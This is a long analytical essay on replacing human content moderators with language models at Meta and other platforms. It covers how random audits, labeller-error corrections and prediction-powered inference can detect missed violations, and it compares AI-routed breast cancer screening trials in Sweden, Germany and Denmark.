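Supporters of the change reasonably reply that the new models need far fewer labels. When Facebook told its reviewers to treat bogus COVID-19 cures as a risk of physical harm, an older classifier could learn the new rule only after people had labelled posts under it. With an LLM, staff can add the written rule to the model's instructions and it can apply the rule the same day, because it already learned what a miracle cure is during its general training.

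Meta says that in early tests, its system identified a fake website posing as a popular sporting goods store from the combination of the store's real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. The company says the new systems also interpret regional code words, slang and emoji. If so, they should help most with rare violations and smaller languages, where platforms never had enough labelled examples to train a good classifier.

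This reply is convincing about training, though Meta's practice suggests that written rules are not quite enough. heise reports that the company trained its LLMs partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. A rule against praising violence, for example, leaves open what counts as praise, and reviewers settle that case by case. Appeals are useful training data because they are disputed cases that somebody has looked at twice. But they are selective labels, since a violation that nobody reported never produces an appeal.

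Testing also requires human labels, and using an LLM does not reduce the number needed. To estimate, within about three percentage points, how often a model wrongly removes posts in Amharic, Meta would need several hundred human decisions on removed posts, whether the model learned from a million examples or from a page of instructions.

Another argument for having fewer human labels is that people suffer to produce them. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from Australia's RMIT University, reports that moderators for TikTok, YouTube and Meta have had to watch beheadings and child sexual abuse. At one firm, 140 former moderators were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Meta says repetitive review of graphic content is one of the first tasks it will hand to software. Anyone who wants to keep a supply of human labels has to explain which ones justify this harm, and a few thousand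 carefully chosen labels are much easier to justify than millions of routine ones.

### What Meta's regular reports show

Meta publishes a measure called precision, the share of its removals that were correct. To estimate it, people label a sample of removed content, as Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains. Sometimes two people label the same item, and if they disagree, a third decides. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

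This is better evidence for Meta than the 13% figure, because the company has explained the method. If LLMs had caused many wrongful removals, precision should have fallen, but on Instagram it rose. However, mistakes were already falling before most of the replacement. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75% since it began trying to remove less speech in January 2025. Precision also doesn't count missed violations.

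Even at 92%, about one removal in twelve on Instagram is a mistake. In December, Meta instead reported its mistakes as a share of all content, saying it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces that people produced in the quarter. That limit would still allow hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

Automation may also change how mistakes are distributed, because one model can make the same error everywhere at once, while a thousand reviewers will misjudge different posts. The employees who spoke to the *Guardian* similarly said that software acts so fast that each fault affects more users. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that in the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period". Meta didn't say which system had the bug.

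Those should show up in prevalence, the other regular measure. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits LLMs, which it used "to close enforcement gaps". Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributes to real-world events. Both explanations are plausible, but Meta has published no analysis separating the effect of the models from that of events in either case.

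In March, Meta said that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. It did not say whether the AI would label the samples or only assist the people who do. If the AI labels them and resembles the model that enforces the rules, both could misclassify the same harmful post, which would then stay up and be counted as harmless.

None of this evidence measures label drift, because none of it comes from having reviewers judge old posts a second time. The test results compare models with people at a single point in time, the employees describe enforcement errors, and the regular reports don't separate changes in content from changes in labelling.

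Meta's reports do, however, show how much labelling can affect measured prevalence. In the last quarter of 2025, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better training and workflows for reviewers, which had changed how they labelled the samples. If that is right, a change in labelling alone raised the figure by about half, proportionally more than the fall on Facebook that Meta credits to LLMs. This isn't evidence that replacing reviewers makes labels drift, because the cause was new training for reviewers.

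### The Oversight Board's support and conditions

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, welcomed the change with reservations. Its four co-chairs responded within days of the March announcement (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They thought the new systems could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers some of the worst material. They also accepted that human review alone can't cover content on this scale.

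They warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and may not keep up with fast-moving crises. They asked Meta to publish the results of its tests and of its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, so that outsiders could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also wanted independent oversight and an explanation of how companies align LLMs with human rights standards.

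Aswad and colleagues also make it a condition that companies regularly audit the models' actual performance and use the results for "human-in-the-loop" retraining, in which people correct a model's decisions and engineers use the corrections as labels to train it. Meta can only do this if it keeps enough people who can judge the posts for themselves.

On 4 June, the Board also recommended clearer explanations and more effective appeals for disabled accounts, with human review in difficult cases, according to Infobae. Meta doesn't have to follow the Board's recommendations. By the end of 2025, it had responded to 326 of them and committed to implementing 80%, or to exploring whether it could.

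### Wrongful bans and the 657 cases

A wrongly punished user is most likely to reach a human reviewer on appeal. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's software was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only through more AI. This seems to conflict with Meta's statement that people make the final decision on such appeals. Both could be true if software handles the first stage and most users never get past it, but checking this would require Meta to publish how many appeals reach a person.

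Repro Uncensored, an outside group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries between January and June 2026. An Infobae article says that 514 of them, or 78%, were on Meta's platforms, though its subheading and some other news reports place all of them there. The lower figure is more credible because it comes with a breakdown, which a careless summary could easily have left out.

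The group had counted 210 cases on Meta in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose from about 18 to 86. That is nearly a fivefold increase, or more than sixfold using the figure of 657. The count includes only incidents that one organisation could document, and it would rise if more people heard of the group. As Infobae notes, the cases don't show that each decision was wrong or that AI made it. Among the 296 cases with a reported appeal, the group documented a reply in only 98, and it isn't known whether a person wrote any of those replies.

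There is no equivalent count of missed violations. Dupré mentions *Futurism*'s reporting that Meta left up AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users had reported them, but such examples cannot show whether missed violations have become more common since the change.

### TikTok's cuts and the European reports

TikTok is making similar cuts. In July 2026 it said it planned to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, the department that handles moderation. RMIT reports that TikTok attributed the cuts to its adoption of "the latest technological innovations" and may also outsource work. TikTok had already cut its moderation team in Singapore several times.

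Meta is reducing its use of outside firms and says it will strengthen its own specialists, while TikTok is cutting its own staff and may outsource more. Some of the 300 TikTok jobs may therefore reappear at a contractor, where people would still make the decisions. Some of Meta's cuts affect people who produce labels. In February it ended a contract that had employed more than 1,000 annotators in Kenya, and 720 jobs were at risk at a Dublin contractor that does both content moderation and AI training.

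Job losses are a crude guide to the supply of labels, because one moderator may decide hundreds of posts a day while a policy specialist decides none. The European Union's Digital Services Act provides more useful evidence by requiring very large platforms to report how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Meta has moved its other transparency reports to a half-yearly schedule to match its reports under the Act. Meta's (2024) report on Facebook under the Act predates the replacement of reviewers with LLMs, so it can serve only as a baseline for later reports.

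Comparing the reports over time could show, for example, whether human review is disappearing faster in Maltese than in German, but not what is happening in languages such as Amharic or Burmese, which are not official EU languages. The reported error rates can also be misleading. If a platform counts only the decisions it later reverses as errors, its error rate will fall when fewer appeals succeed, even if the software makes just as many mistakes.

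## Random audits of content nobody has flagged

An error rate based on reversed decisions covers only decisions that somebody challenged. Facebook (2021) acknowledged a similar gap in its "proactive rate", the share of removed content that its software finds before any user reports it. The rate had passed 97% for hate speech, but the company said it "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

To find missed violations, people have to look at content that neither software nor users flagged. In a random audit, an operator picks cases at random, regardless of the model's score, and reviewers label every one. Meta and YouTube both run these audits to estimate how much violating content people see.

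### How Meta and YouTube draw their samples

Meta's *Prevalence metric* explains that the company estimates prevalence by sampling views of content on Facebook and Instagram. Reviewers label the sampled content as violating or not, judging the whole post even if the user saw only part of it.

Meta samples views, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post seen once (Facebook, 2019). This makes sense for measuring users' exposure, but it makes prevalence an indirect test of a classifier. Prevalence includes all 10,000 views that a violation received before the classifier caught it, but omits a violation that the classifier missed and nobody viewed.

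YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate. YouTube samples videos that people have viewed, has reviewers check them against its rules, and estimates the share of views that went to violating videos. The rate excludes spam, as well as livestreams that aren't later available as ordinary videos. Meta's figure covers the parts of its platforms that account for more than 90% of views but excludes private messages, so it doesn't measure how much abuse those messages contain.

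Both companies publish a 95% confidence interval to account for random sampling error, but YouTube warns that its interval does not account for reviewers' mistakes. Staff shortages can also disrupt these audits. YouTube could not review all its samples for four weeks in spring 2020.

### Why the estimate does not depend on the classifier

In the simplest audit, every view has the same chance of selection, and the violating share of the sample is the estimate of the violating share of all views. An operator can also sample some content more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Meta does this for certain types of violation, and gives the example of drawing more views from Groups than from Feed if violations are more common in Groups.

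The fullest public account of such a correction comes from engineers at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this estimator:

estimated prevalence = Σ (vᵢ × yᵢ ÷ pᵢ) ÷ Σ (vᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

The sums run over the items drawn. For each item, vᵢ is its number of views that day, yᵢ is 1 if it violates the rules and 0 if it doesn't, and pᵢ is the chance of picking it on a single draw. If two items have equal views but one is a tenth as likely to be picked, that item counts ten times as much when it is drawn.

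On any one draw, an item adds v × y ÷ p to the upper sum with probability p, and otherwise adds nothing. Its average contribution is p × (v × y ÷ p), which is v × y. The p also cancels in the lower sum, so the estimate approaches violating views divided by all views as the sample grows, whatever probabilities the operator chose. A classifier's scores can influence which items reviewers see, and bad scores will make the estimate less precise, but they won't bias it in a large sample.

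Dobi and colleagues checked this in a simulation by making the classifier progressively worse at separating violations from harmless items. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the confidence interval widened by up to 63%.

The cancellation only works if every item has some chance of selection. If an operator never samples posts with very low scores, the audit will miss the same violations as the review queue. Pinterest therefore adds a small constant to every score when it calculates the chances of selection. It gives a typical score to items without one, such as new posts.

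### What an audit costs

In the 100,000-case example, people read 5,000 cases. The 95,000 unread cases contained 100 positives at first and 300 after a new kind of positive appeared. The table shows what a random audit of the unread cases would find.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Positives among the 95,000 unread cases | 100 | 300 |
| Positives expected in an audit of 1,000 | 1 | 3 |
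| Chance that an audit of 1,000 finds none | 35% | 4% |
| Positives expected in an audit of 10,000 | 11 | 32 |
| Cases marked positive in an audit of 10,000 if auditors wrongly mark 1% of negatives | 110 | 131 |

An audit of 1,000 cases is too small to measure the change. Before the change, it would find three or more positives about 9% of the time, and after the change it would find one or none about 18% of the time. If it found none, the operator could be 95% confident only that the unread cases contained fewer than about 285 positives. Meta has the same problem with rare violations, for which it publishes only an upper limit.

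With 10,000 cases, the count would typically be 11, give or take about 3, before the change and 32, give or take about 6, after it, so the two would rarely be confused. But the auditors would read twice as many cases as the reviewers in the queue, and the operator's reduction in human labels would shrink from 95% to 85%.

Detecting a new kind of violation takes fewer labels than measuring how common it is. An audit of 1,000 items has an 88% chance of including at least one of the 200 new positives. If the auditor recognises it as a violation, engineers can search for others like it. The queue would not have supplied any examples, though a single one doesn't prove that missed violations have tripled.

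The number of labels an audit needs depends on how rare the violations are and hardly at all on the size of the platform. If the example had 100 million cases in the same proportions, the queue would hold 5 million, and an audit of 10,000 would add 0.2% to the reviewers' work. The extra work is therefore a weak objection to a single audit at a company as large as Meta.

The objection is stronger when the company wants separate answers for each language or type of violation. Auditing 10,000 cases in each of 80 languages would take 800,000 labels. If only one case in 100,000 is a violation, an audit of 10,000 will find nothing about nine times out of ten. The auditors' time also has other uses. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook has to divide its reviewers' hours between labelling content to train models and enforcing the rules.

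User reports are cheaper than random audits but a poor substitute for them. Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of violating content on Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Some people don't report violating content because they went looking for it.

### When the auditors make mistakes

Almost every case in a random audit is negative, so even careful auditors can produce more false positives than true positives. If they wrongly mark 1% of negatives, an audit of 10,000 cases will contain about 100 false positives and 11 true positives. After the change, the number of cases marked positive rises from about 110 to 131. That difference of 21 is only a little larger than the typical chance variation between two such audits, which is about 15. These auditors would need nearly six times as many labels to show the change as clearly as perfect auditors would.

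An error rate of 1% is not pessimistic. Pinterest tested various labellers on a set of content labelled by its policy experts. In one policy area, a single trained reviewer had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points higher than a majority vote of three language models. The reviewer therefore marked at least 2.7% of the negatives as positive, although the test set probably contained more borderline cases than a random sample would.

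A correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 can remove the effect of such errors:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here f is the share of negatives that auditors wrongly mark as positive, and r is their sensitivity, the share of positives they catch. In the example, f is 1% and r is 100%. The measured prevalence before the change is 1.104%, so the corrected prevalence is 0.104 ÷ 99, or about 0.105%, which matches the true prevalence of one in 950.

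But the operator has to know f very accurately. If it believes f is 0.9%, the correction gives about 0.21%, twice the true figure, and if it believes f is 1.2%, the correction gives a negative rate, which is impossible. To estimate an f of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, experts would have to check auditors' decisions on about 38,000 negatives, four times as many cases as the audit itself. The correction also fails when r is close to f, because auditors who mark negatives nearly as often as positives provide almost no information.

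Another assumption is that f is fixed. Auditors may make more mistakes on widely viewed or ambiguous posts than on a convenient test set, so Dobi and colleagues estimate the error rates from items drawn in the same random way as the audit. The rates can also change over time. If f rose from 1% to 1.2% because auditors had become slightly stricter, an audit of 10,000 items would show 20 more positives, which is almost exactly the increase that the tripling of missed positives would produce.

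Meta's figures had already shown this problem before a change in labelling raised Instagram's nudity figure in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in measured violent content on Facebook to better training for the people who label the samples. In the third quarter of 2025, prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* quotes Meta as saying that these rises were "largely" due to changes in reviewer training and workflows.

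If the retrained reviewers were more accurate, the earlier figures were too low. An operator can measure how much of a rise comes from the change in labelling by having the retrained reviewers label an old sample again. Pinterest periodically relabels past samples to keep its figures comparable. Old samples also need relabelling when the rules change. YouTube said that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised its violative view rate in early 2025.

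Asking several people to label the same item, as Meta sometimes does, also helps. If reviewers made mistakes independently, having two label each case and a third settle disagreements would reduce the 100 false positives in the example to about 3, for slightly more than twice the labels. In practice, reviewers tend to misjudge the same borderline posts. On Pinterest's test set, taking the majority label of three reviewers lowered the false positive rate by 1.9 points. If a single reviewer's rate was 2.7%, the majority's was 0.8%, compared with about 0.2% if their mistakes had been independent.

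### Getting more from each human label

Audits can use fewer labels by sampling content with high risk scores more heavily, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Pinterest sets an item's chance of selection roughly in proportion to its views multiplied by its risk score. In three policy areas, this increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with sampling by views alone. Favoring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power in their simulation, the confidence interval became 2.9 times wider, because a few items with a very small chance of selection dominated the result.

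This method helps least with violations the model doesn't recognise. Suppose that 60 of the 100 original missed positives are among the 9,500 unread cases with the highest scores, and auditors draw half of a 1,000-case sample from those cases. Before the change, they would find three or four positives instead of one. But the 200 new positives all have low scores, and the audit now includes fewer low-scoring cases, so its chance of including at least one new positive falls from 88% to 69%. The weighted estimate is still correct on average, but an operator worried about new kinds of violation should keep a good part of the sample purely random.

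Another approach is to estimate each reviewer's errors rather than assume the same error rate for everyone. Facebook built a system called CLARA ("Confidence of Labels and Raters") to do this. According to Facebook (2020), it takes several labels for each item, and sometimes a model's scores, and jointly estimates the overall prevalence, the true label of each item and how often each reviewer confuses one category with another. A reviewer who often disagrees with colleagues on clear cases gets less weight. The accompanying paper, *CLARA* (2020), describes how the system also estimates the uncertainty of the combined decision.

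Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence of accuracy if they all misunderstand a rule in the same way. If an audit uses a classifier's scores to estimate the true labels, its result depends partly on the classifier, a dependence that random audits are supposed to avoid. Having experts label a sample separately would help reveal both problems.

Prediction-powered inference uses people to correct machine labels. A model labels every case, and people label a small random sample of the same cases:

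estimate = average machine label on all cases + average of (human label − machine label) on the sample

Suppose a language model marks 0.30% of the 95,000 unread cases as positive. People label a sample of 10,000 of these cases and find 11 positives, where the model had marked 30. The model's rate in the sample was 0.19 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the unread cases is 0.11%. If the model misses a new kind of violation, the human labels will correct for that too, as long as the sample is large enough to include some examples.

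The saving in human labels depends on how often people and the model disagree. Before the change, positives make up about 11 of every 10,000 unread cases. If the model is wrong on 3 in 10,000, the method needs less than a third as many human labels for the same precision. If it is wrong on 100 in 10,000 (99% accuracy), adding its labels at full weight makes the estimate less precise than using the human sample alone. A statistician can give poor machine labels less weight, but those labels then save little work.

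Some methods reuse an earlier human or expert-guided sample instead of collecting a new one. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Pinterest shows different versions of its service to different users. Labelling new samples for every version would be slow and expensive, so the company converts existing model scores into estimated probabilities of a violation. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) similarly uses an existing classifier to track toxic comments over time on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube.

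Estimating missed violations from scores works as long as the relationship between scores and violations stays the same. In the 100,000-case example, the chance that a low-scoring case was a violation rose from about 1 in 950 before the change to 3 in 950 after it. An estimate based on the old relationship would still give 100 missed violations when there were 300.

### Audits that language models label

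Pinterest uses a language model to label its audit samples. The system has run every day for more than a year. It labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each of three policy areas that Dobi and colleagues describe, enough to detect week-to-week changes in prevalence of about 5 to 6.5%. When human reviewers did the labeling, Pinterest measured prevalence monthly or quarterly. The company estimates that labels now cost about 95% less.

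The model that labels the samples is separate from the models that enforce Pinterest's rules, and its labels don't lead to action against any post or user. The enforcement models' scores affect only how likely each item is to be sampled, so no enforcement model is used to check its own decisions. The labelling model and an enforcement model may still miss the same unfamiliar violation.

Policy experts review the model's instructions and label a "golden set" of test cases, which *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes as the benchmark for the company's labelling systems. Pinterest doesn't launch a measurement until the model's results are close enough to expert and majority-vote human labels. After that, people label a random subsample of each day's items. If prevalence appears to jump, experts check the positives that contributed most to the rise.

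The golden set matters whenever Pinterest changes models, because the change could alter measured prevalence even if users saw the same content. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 percentage points fewer of the violations than a single human reviewer did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 points more. A majority vote of three language models caught 5 points fewer than the human reviewer in that area and 0.4 points fewer in another. These are Pinterest's own results, and it keeps its absolute prevalence and error rates confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the remaining errors distort the published trends.

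Expert checks on a sudden rise also miss violations that the language model labels as harmless, because those don't cause a rise. Only people reading a random sample would find them. In the 100,000-case example, a language model could label all 95,000 unread cases in a day, but if it didn't recognise the new kind of violation, people would still have to read about 1,000 random cases to have an 88% chance of seeing one.

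Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a system in another part of the company's business that uses language models to identify which data need privacy protection. The models' labels never automatically become the reference labels that engineers use to test them. People decide uncertain and high-risk cases, and the system records every change to a reference label. Meta warns that without these safeguards, a classifier "can appear to improve while drifting away from the policy intent".

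It isn't clear whether Meta follows the same rule now that it uses AI to help measure prevalence. In March 2026 Meta said its experts would remain in charge of measuring performance, but the overview of its enforcement report for the first half of the year doesn't say who or what labelled the samples.

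## Breast cancer screening with AI deciding how many radiologists read

Platforms rarely learn about the violations their moderators miss, but a tumour missed in breast cancer screening often grows until the woman notices a lump or her next mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) shows it. Screening programmes can therefore count some of the cancers that both software and radiologists missed, without paying anyone to read more scans. Researchers in Sweden, Germany and Denmark have studied programmes in which software helps decide how much human reading a scan gets.

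### Double reading and the risk score

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every screening mammogram. They can send a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than reading by one radiologist. Programmes like the one in that study find about five cancers per 1,000 women, so the second reader accounts for a little under a tenth of them. Finding these extra cancers takes a lot of radiologists' time, because about 995 of every 1,000 women screened turn out to have no detectable cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

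Lång and colleagues ran a Swedish trial called MASAI to test whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reader. A commercial program, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and all others went to one. The radiologists could see the score. For scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists looked at these marks only after examining the images without them.

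The table shows where radiologists found the cancers among roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group. It leaves out 306 scans that the software failed to score.

| Risk score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists found 36 cancers among the 36,815 scans that had only one reader. If a second reader finds a tenth more cancers at every AI risk score, a second reading of all these scans would have found three or four more. The true number could be higher, since the cancers that one radiologist misses may also be the ones that the software scores low.

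This routing removes much less human review than the routing in content moderation, where nobody reads most posts. A radiologist still decides every case, and the software only determines whether a second radiologist also reads it.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. Sixteen radiologists read scans from both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

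Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (61,248 against 109,692). They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False positives, meaning women recalled who turned out not to have cancer, were almost the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without it.

Finding more cancers does not always benefit women. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some such cancers would never cause harm. Reassuringly, each group had three low-grade cancers in the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless.

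MASAI used software both to assign about 92% of scans to one radiologist instead of two and to give the radiologists scores and markings. The extra cancers detected therefore don't show that one radiologist without the software could replace two.

The trial's designers wanted the software to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on scans they knew were low-risk and miss fewer cancers on scans they knew were high-risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall women with the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of these women. Even so, every decision on a scored scan was an assisted label, because the radiologist knew the score.

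Women were randomly assigned to the control group, where radiologists read their scans without any AI output. This produced independent labels, although the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. The control group therefore served much like a random audit, but it required double reading for half of the women. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that Lång's team is now running the same software on the control group's scans to compare how radiologists treat low-scoring and high-scoring cases with and without the score.

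### PRAIM in Germany and the Danish before-and-after study

The German study, PRAIM, was more than four times as large, but its radiologists chose when to use the software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. A program called Vara MG tagged scans as normal if it rated cancer as very unlikely. A woman counted towards the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used Vara's viewing software.

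Two radiologists still read every scan, so the number of readings did not fall. The 56.7% reduction in the paper is for a scenario, described there as fictitious, in which nobody reads the scans that the software tags as normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on those scans, compared with 30 on scans with no tag. But normal scans are also easier to read, and the researchers could not time the radiologists who worked without Vara's viewer, so the tag's effect on reading time is unknown.

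After statistical adjustment, screening with AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 detected without it. The recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. Subtracting the cancers leaves about 31 false positives per 1,000 women with AI and 33 without it.

These results depend heavily on the adjustment. Some radiologists read the scans tagged as normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, so the two groups contained different mixtures of scans. In the raw figures, the AI group had more recalls (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4), and a slightly smaller share of the recalled women had cancer. The adjusted analysis gives most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, and it reverses both differences. Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks that support their method, but MASAI didn't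 need such an adjustment because it assigned women at random. At least one author of the Eisemann study is affiliated with Vara, which makes the AI software.

PRAIM's control group is also a weaker source of independent labels, because radiologists could see the software's normal tag in their list of cases before choosing a viewer. Some who read "without AI" therefore already knew the software's result.

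In November 2021, Denmark's Capital Region began using AI scores to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened in the 13 months before the change with 58,246 screened in the 11 months after it in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (2024). One radiologist read scans that the AI scored 5 or lower, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The region raised the limit for single reading to 7 in May 2022. Readings fell by 33.5%. The number of cancers detected rose from 423 to 480, while false positives fell from 1,452 to 950.

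However, the women in the AI period had waited longer since their previous screening, a median of 993 days compared with 845. That is 17.5% longer, close to the 18% rise in the detection rate. If the number of detectable tumours grows in proportion to the wait, the longer wait could account for nearly the whole increase. This assumption is crude, but it gives reason to treat the rise in detection as weak evidence about the software. The longer wait does not so easily explain why false positives fell by almost a third.

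| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany | Capital Region, Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Observational, radiologists chose | Before and after |
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 461,818 | 118,997 |
| Fall in readings | 44.2% | None (56.7% in a hypothetical scenario) | 33.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) | 8.2 and 7.0 |
| False positives per 1,000, with and without AI | 14.6 and 14.5 | About 31 and 33 (adjusted) | 16.3 and 23.9 |

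Averaging such results would be a mistake. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, pooled MASAI with two other prospective studies but advised against using the pooled figure because the studies addressed different questions. Of the other two, ScreenTrustCAD tested AI as a replacement for one of the two radiologists, and a Korean study tested it as support for radiologists who already worked alone.

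### Which women get a biopsy

In MASAI and PRAIM, a finding counted as cancer only if tissue from a biopsy or an operation confirmed it. A radiologist may recall a woman because the software marked something, but the biopsy can still show that the software was wrong. This gives tissue results an advantage over the crowdworkers' tags in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, where GPT-4's suggestions changed the labels that the researchers used to grade GPT-4.

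But few women have a biopsy. In PRAIM, doctors recommended one for about 10 in 1,000 women screened. Nearly all the others got the label "no cancer" because radiologists saw nothing suspicious, or because further imaging reassured them. The verification bias that Begg and Greenes described therefore remains. If we counted only the cancers that screening detected, the control group's radiologists in MASAI would appear to have caught all 262.

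Developers of screening software know this and use later events to improve their labels. Vara's engineers used the results of women's next screenings to confirm that earlier scans were normal. Transpara's training data include older mammograms in which radiologists had missed a visible cancer, with its location marked afterwards. Such scans are especially valuable because they train the model on cases that the original human labels got wrong.

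Some researchers require more than radiologists' readings before they call a scan normal. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) examined Norwegian scans that had a high AI score but that both radiologists had passed. It counted a woman as free of cancer only if she also had two further negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up.

The choice of follow-up affects how common cancer appears to be. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a systematic review, found a cancer prevalence of 0.64 to 0.71% in studies that counted only cancers detected at screening, and 0.71 to 1.22% in studies that also counted cancers that appeared later. Differences between the populations may explain part of that gap.

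### Cancers that appear between screening rounds

An interval cancer is a cancer that doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next screening is due. In Sweden, researchers can find these cases by matching the women in a trial with a cancer registry. The registry records the cancer whether the software scored the woman's scan 1 or 10, and whether one or two radiologists read it.

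MASAI's main purpose was to compare interval cancer rates. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI as no worse if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI narrowly passed the test. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although Allegretto's article opens by describing a 12% reduction.

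These rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, which makes it possible to estimate sensitivity:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

This gives 80.5% (338 of 420) for the AI group and 73.8% (262 of 355) for the control group. When nobody checks the cases below a threshold, an operator lacks the information that interval cancers provide.

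The number of interval cancers is still an imperfect measure of what radiologists missed, partly because some tumours were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 scans and nothing abnormal in the other 82. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) reviewed 46 cases from a more detailed, three-dimensional type of mammography. Radiologists classified 8 scans as clear misses, 19 as truly negative and 19 as showing only minimal signs. Invisible tumours matter less in a randomised trial, because they should be about equally common in both groups.

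Counts of interval cancers also leave out slow-growing tumours that radiologists miss and that cause no symptoms before the next screening. The MASAI totals suggest there were many of these. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of tumours, but doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

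The other 65 or so may be tumours that AI helped to find early and that the next screening will find in the control group, or they may be tumours that would never have harmed anyone. If the control group also had 420 tumours, its radiologists caught 62% of them rather than 74%. Lång told Allegretto that her team plans to study the next screening round, which should help to distinguish the two explanations.

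Even with these gaps, breast screening is the strongest civilian evidence that routing can be safe. A radiologist still sees every scan, a tissue sample confirms each cancer that screening finds, and a check independent of the model and its users reveals some of the misses. MASAI also had a control group without routing. Facebook and YouTube had no equivalent comparison in 2020, and Meta has published none for its language models.

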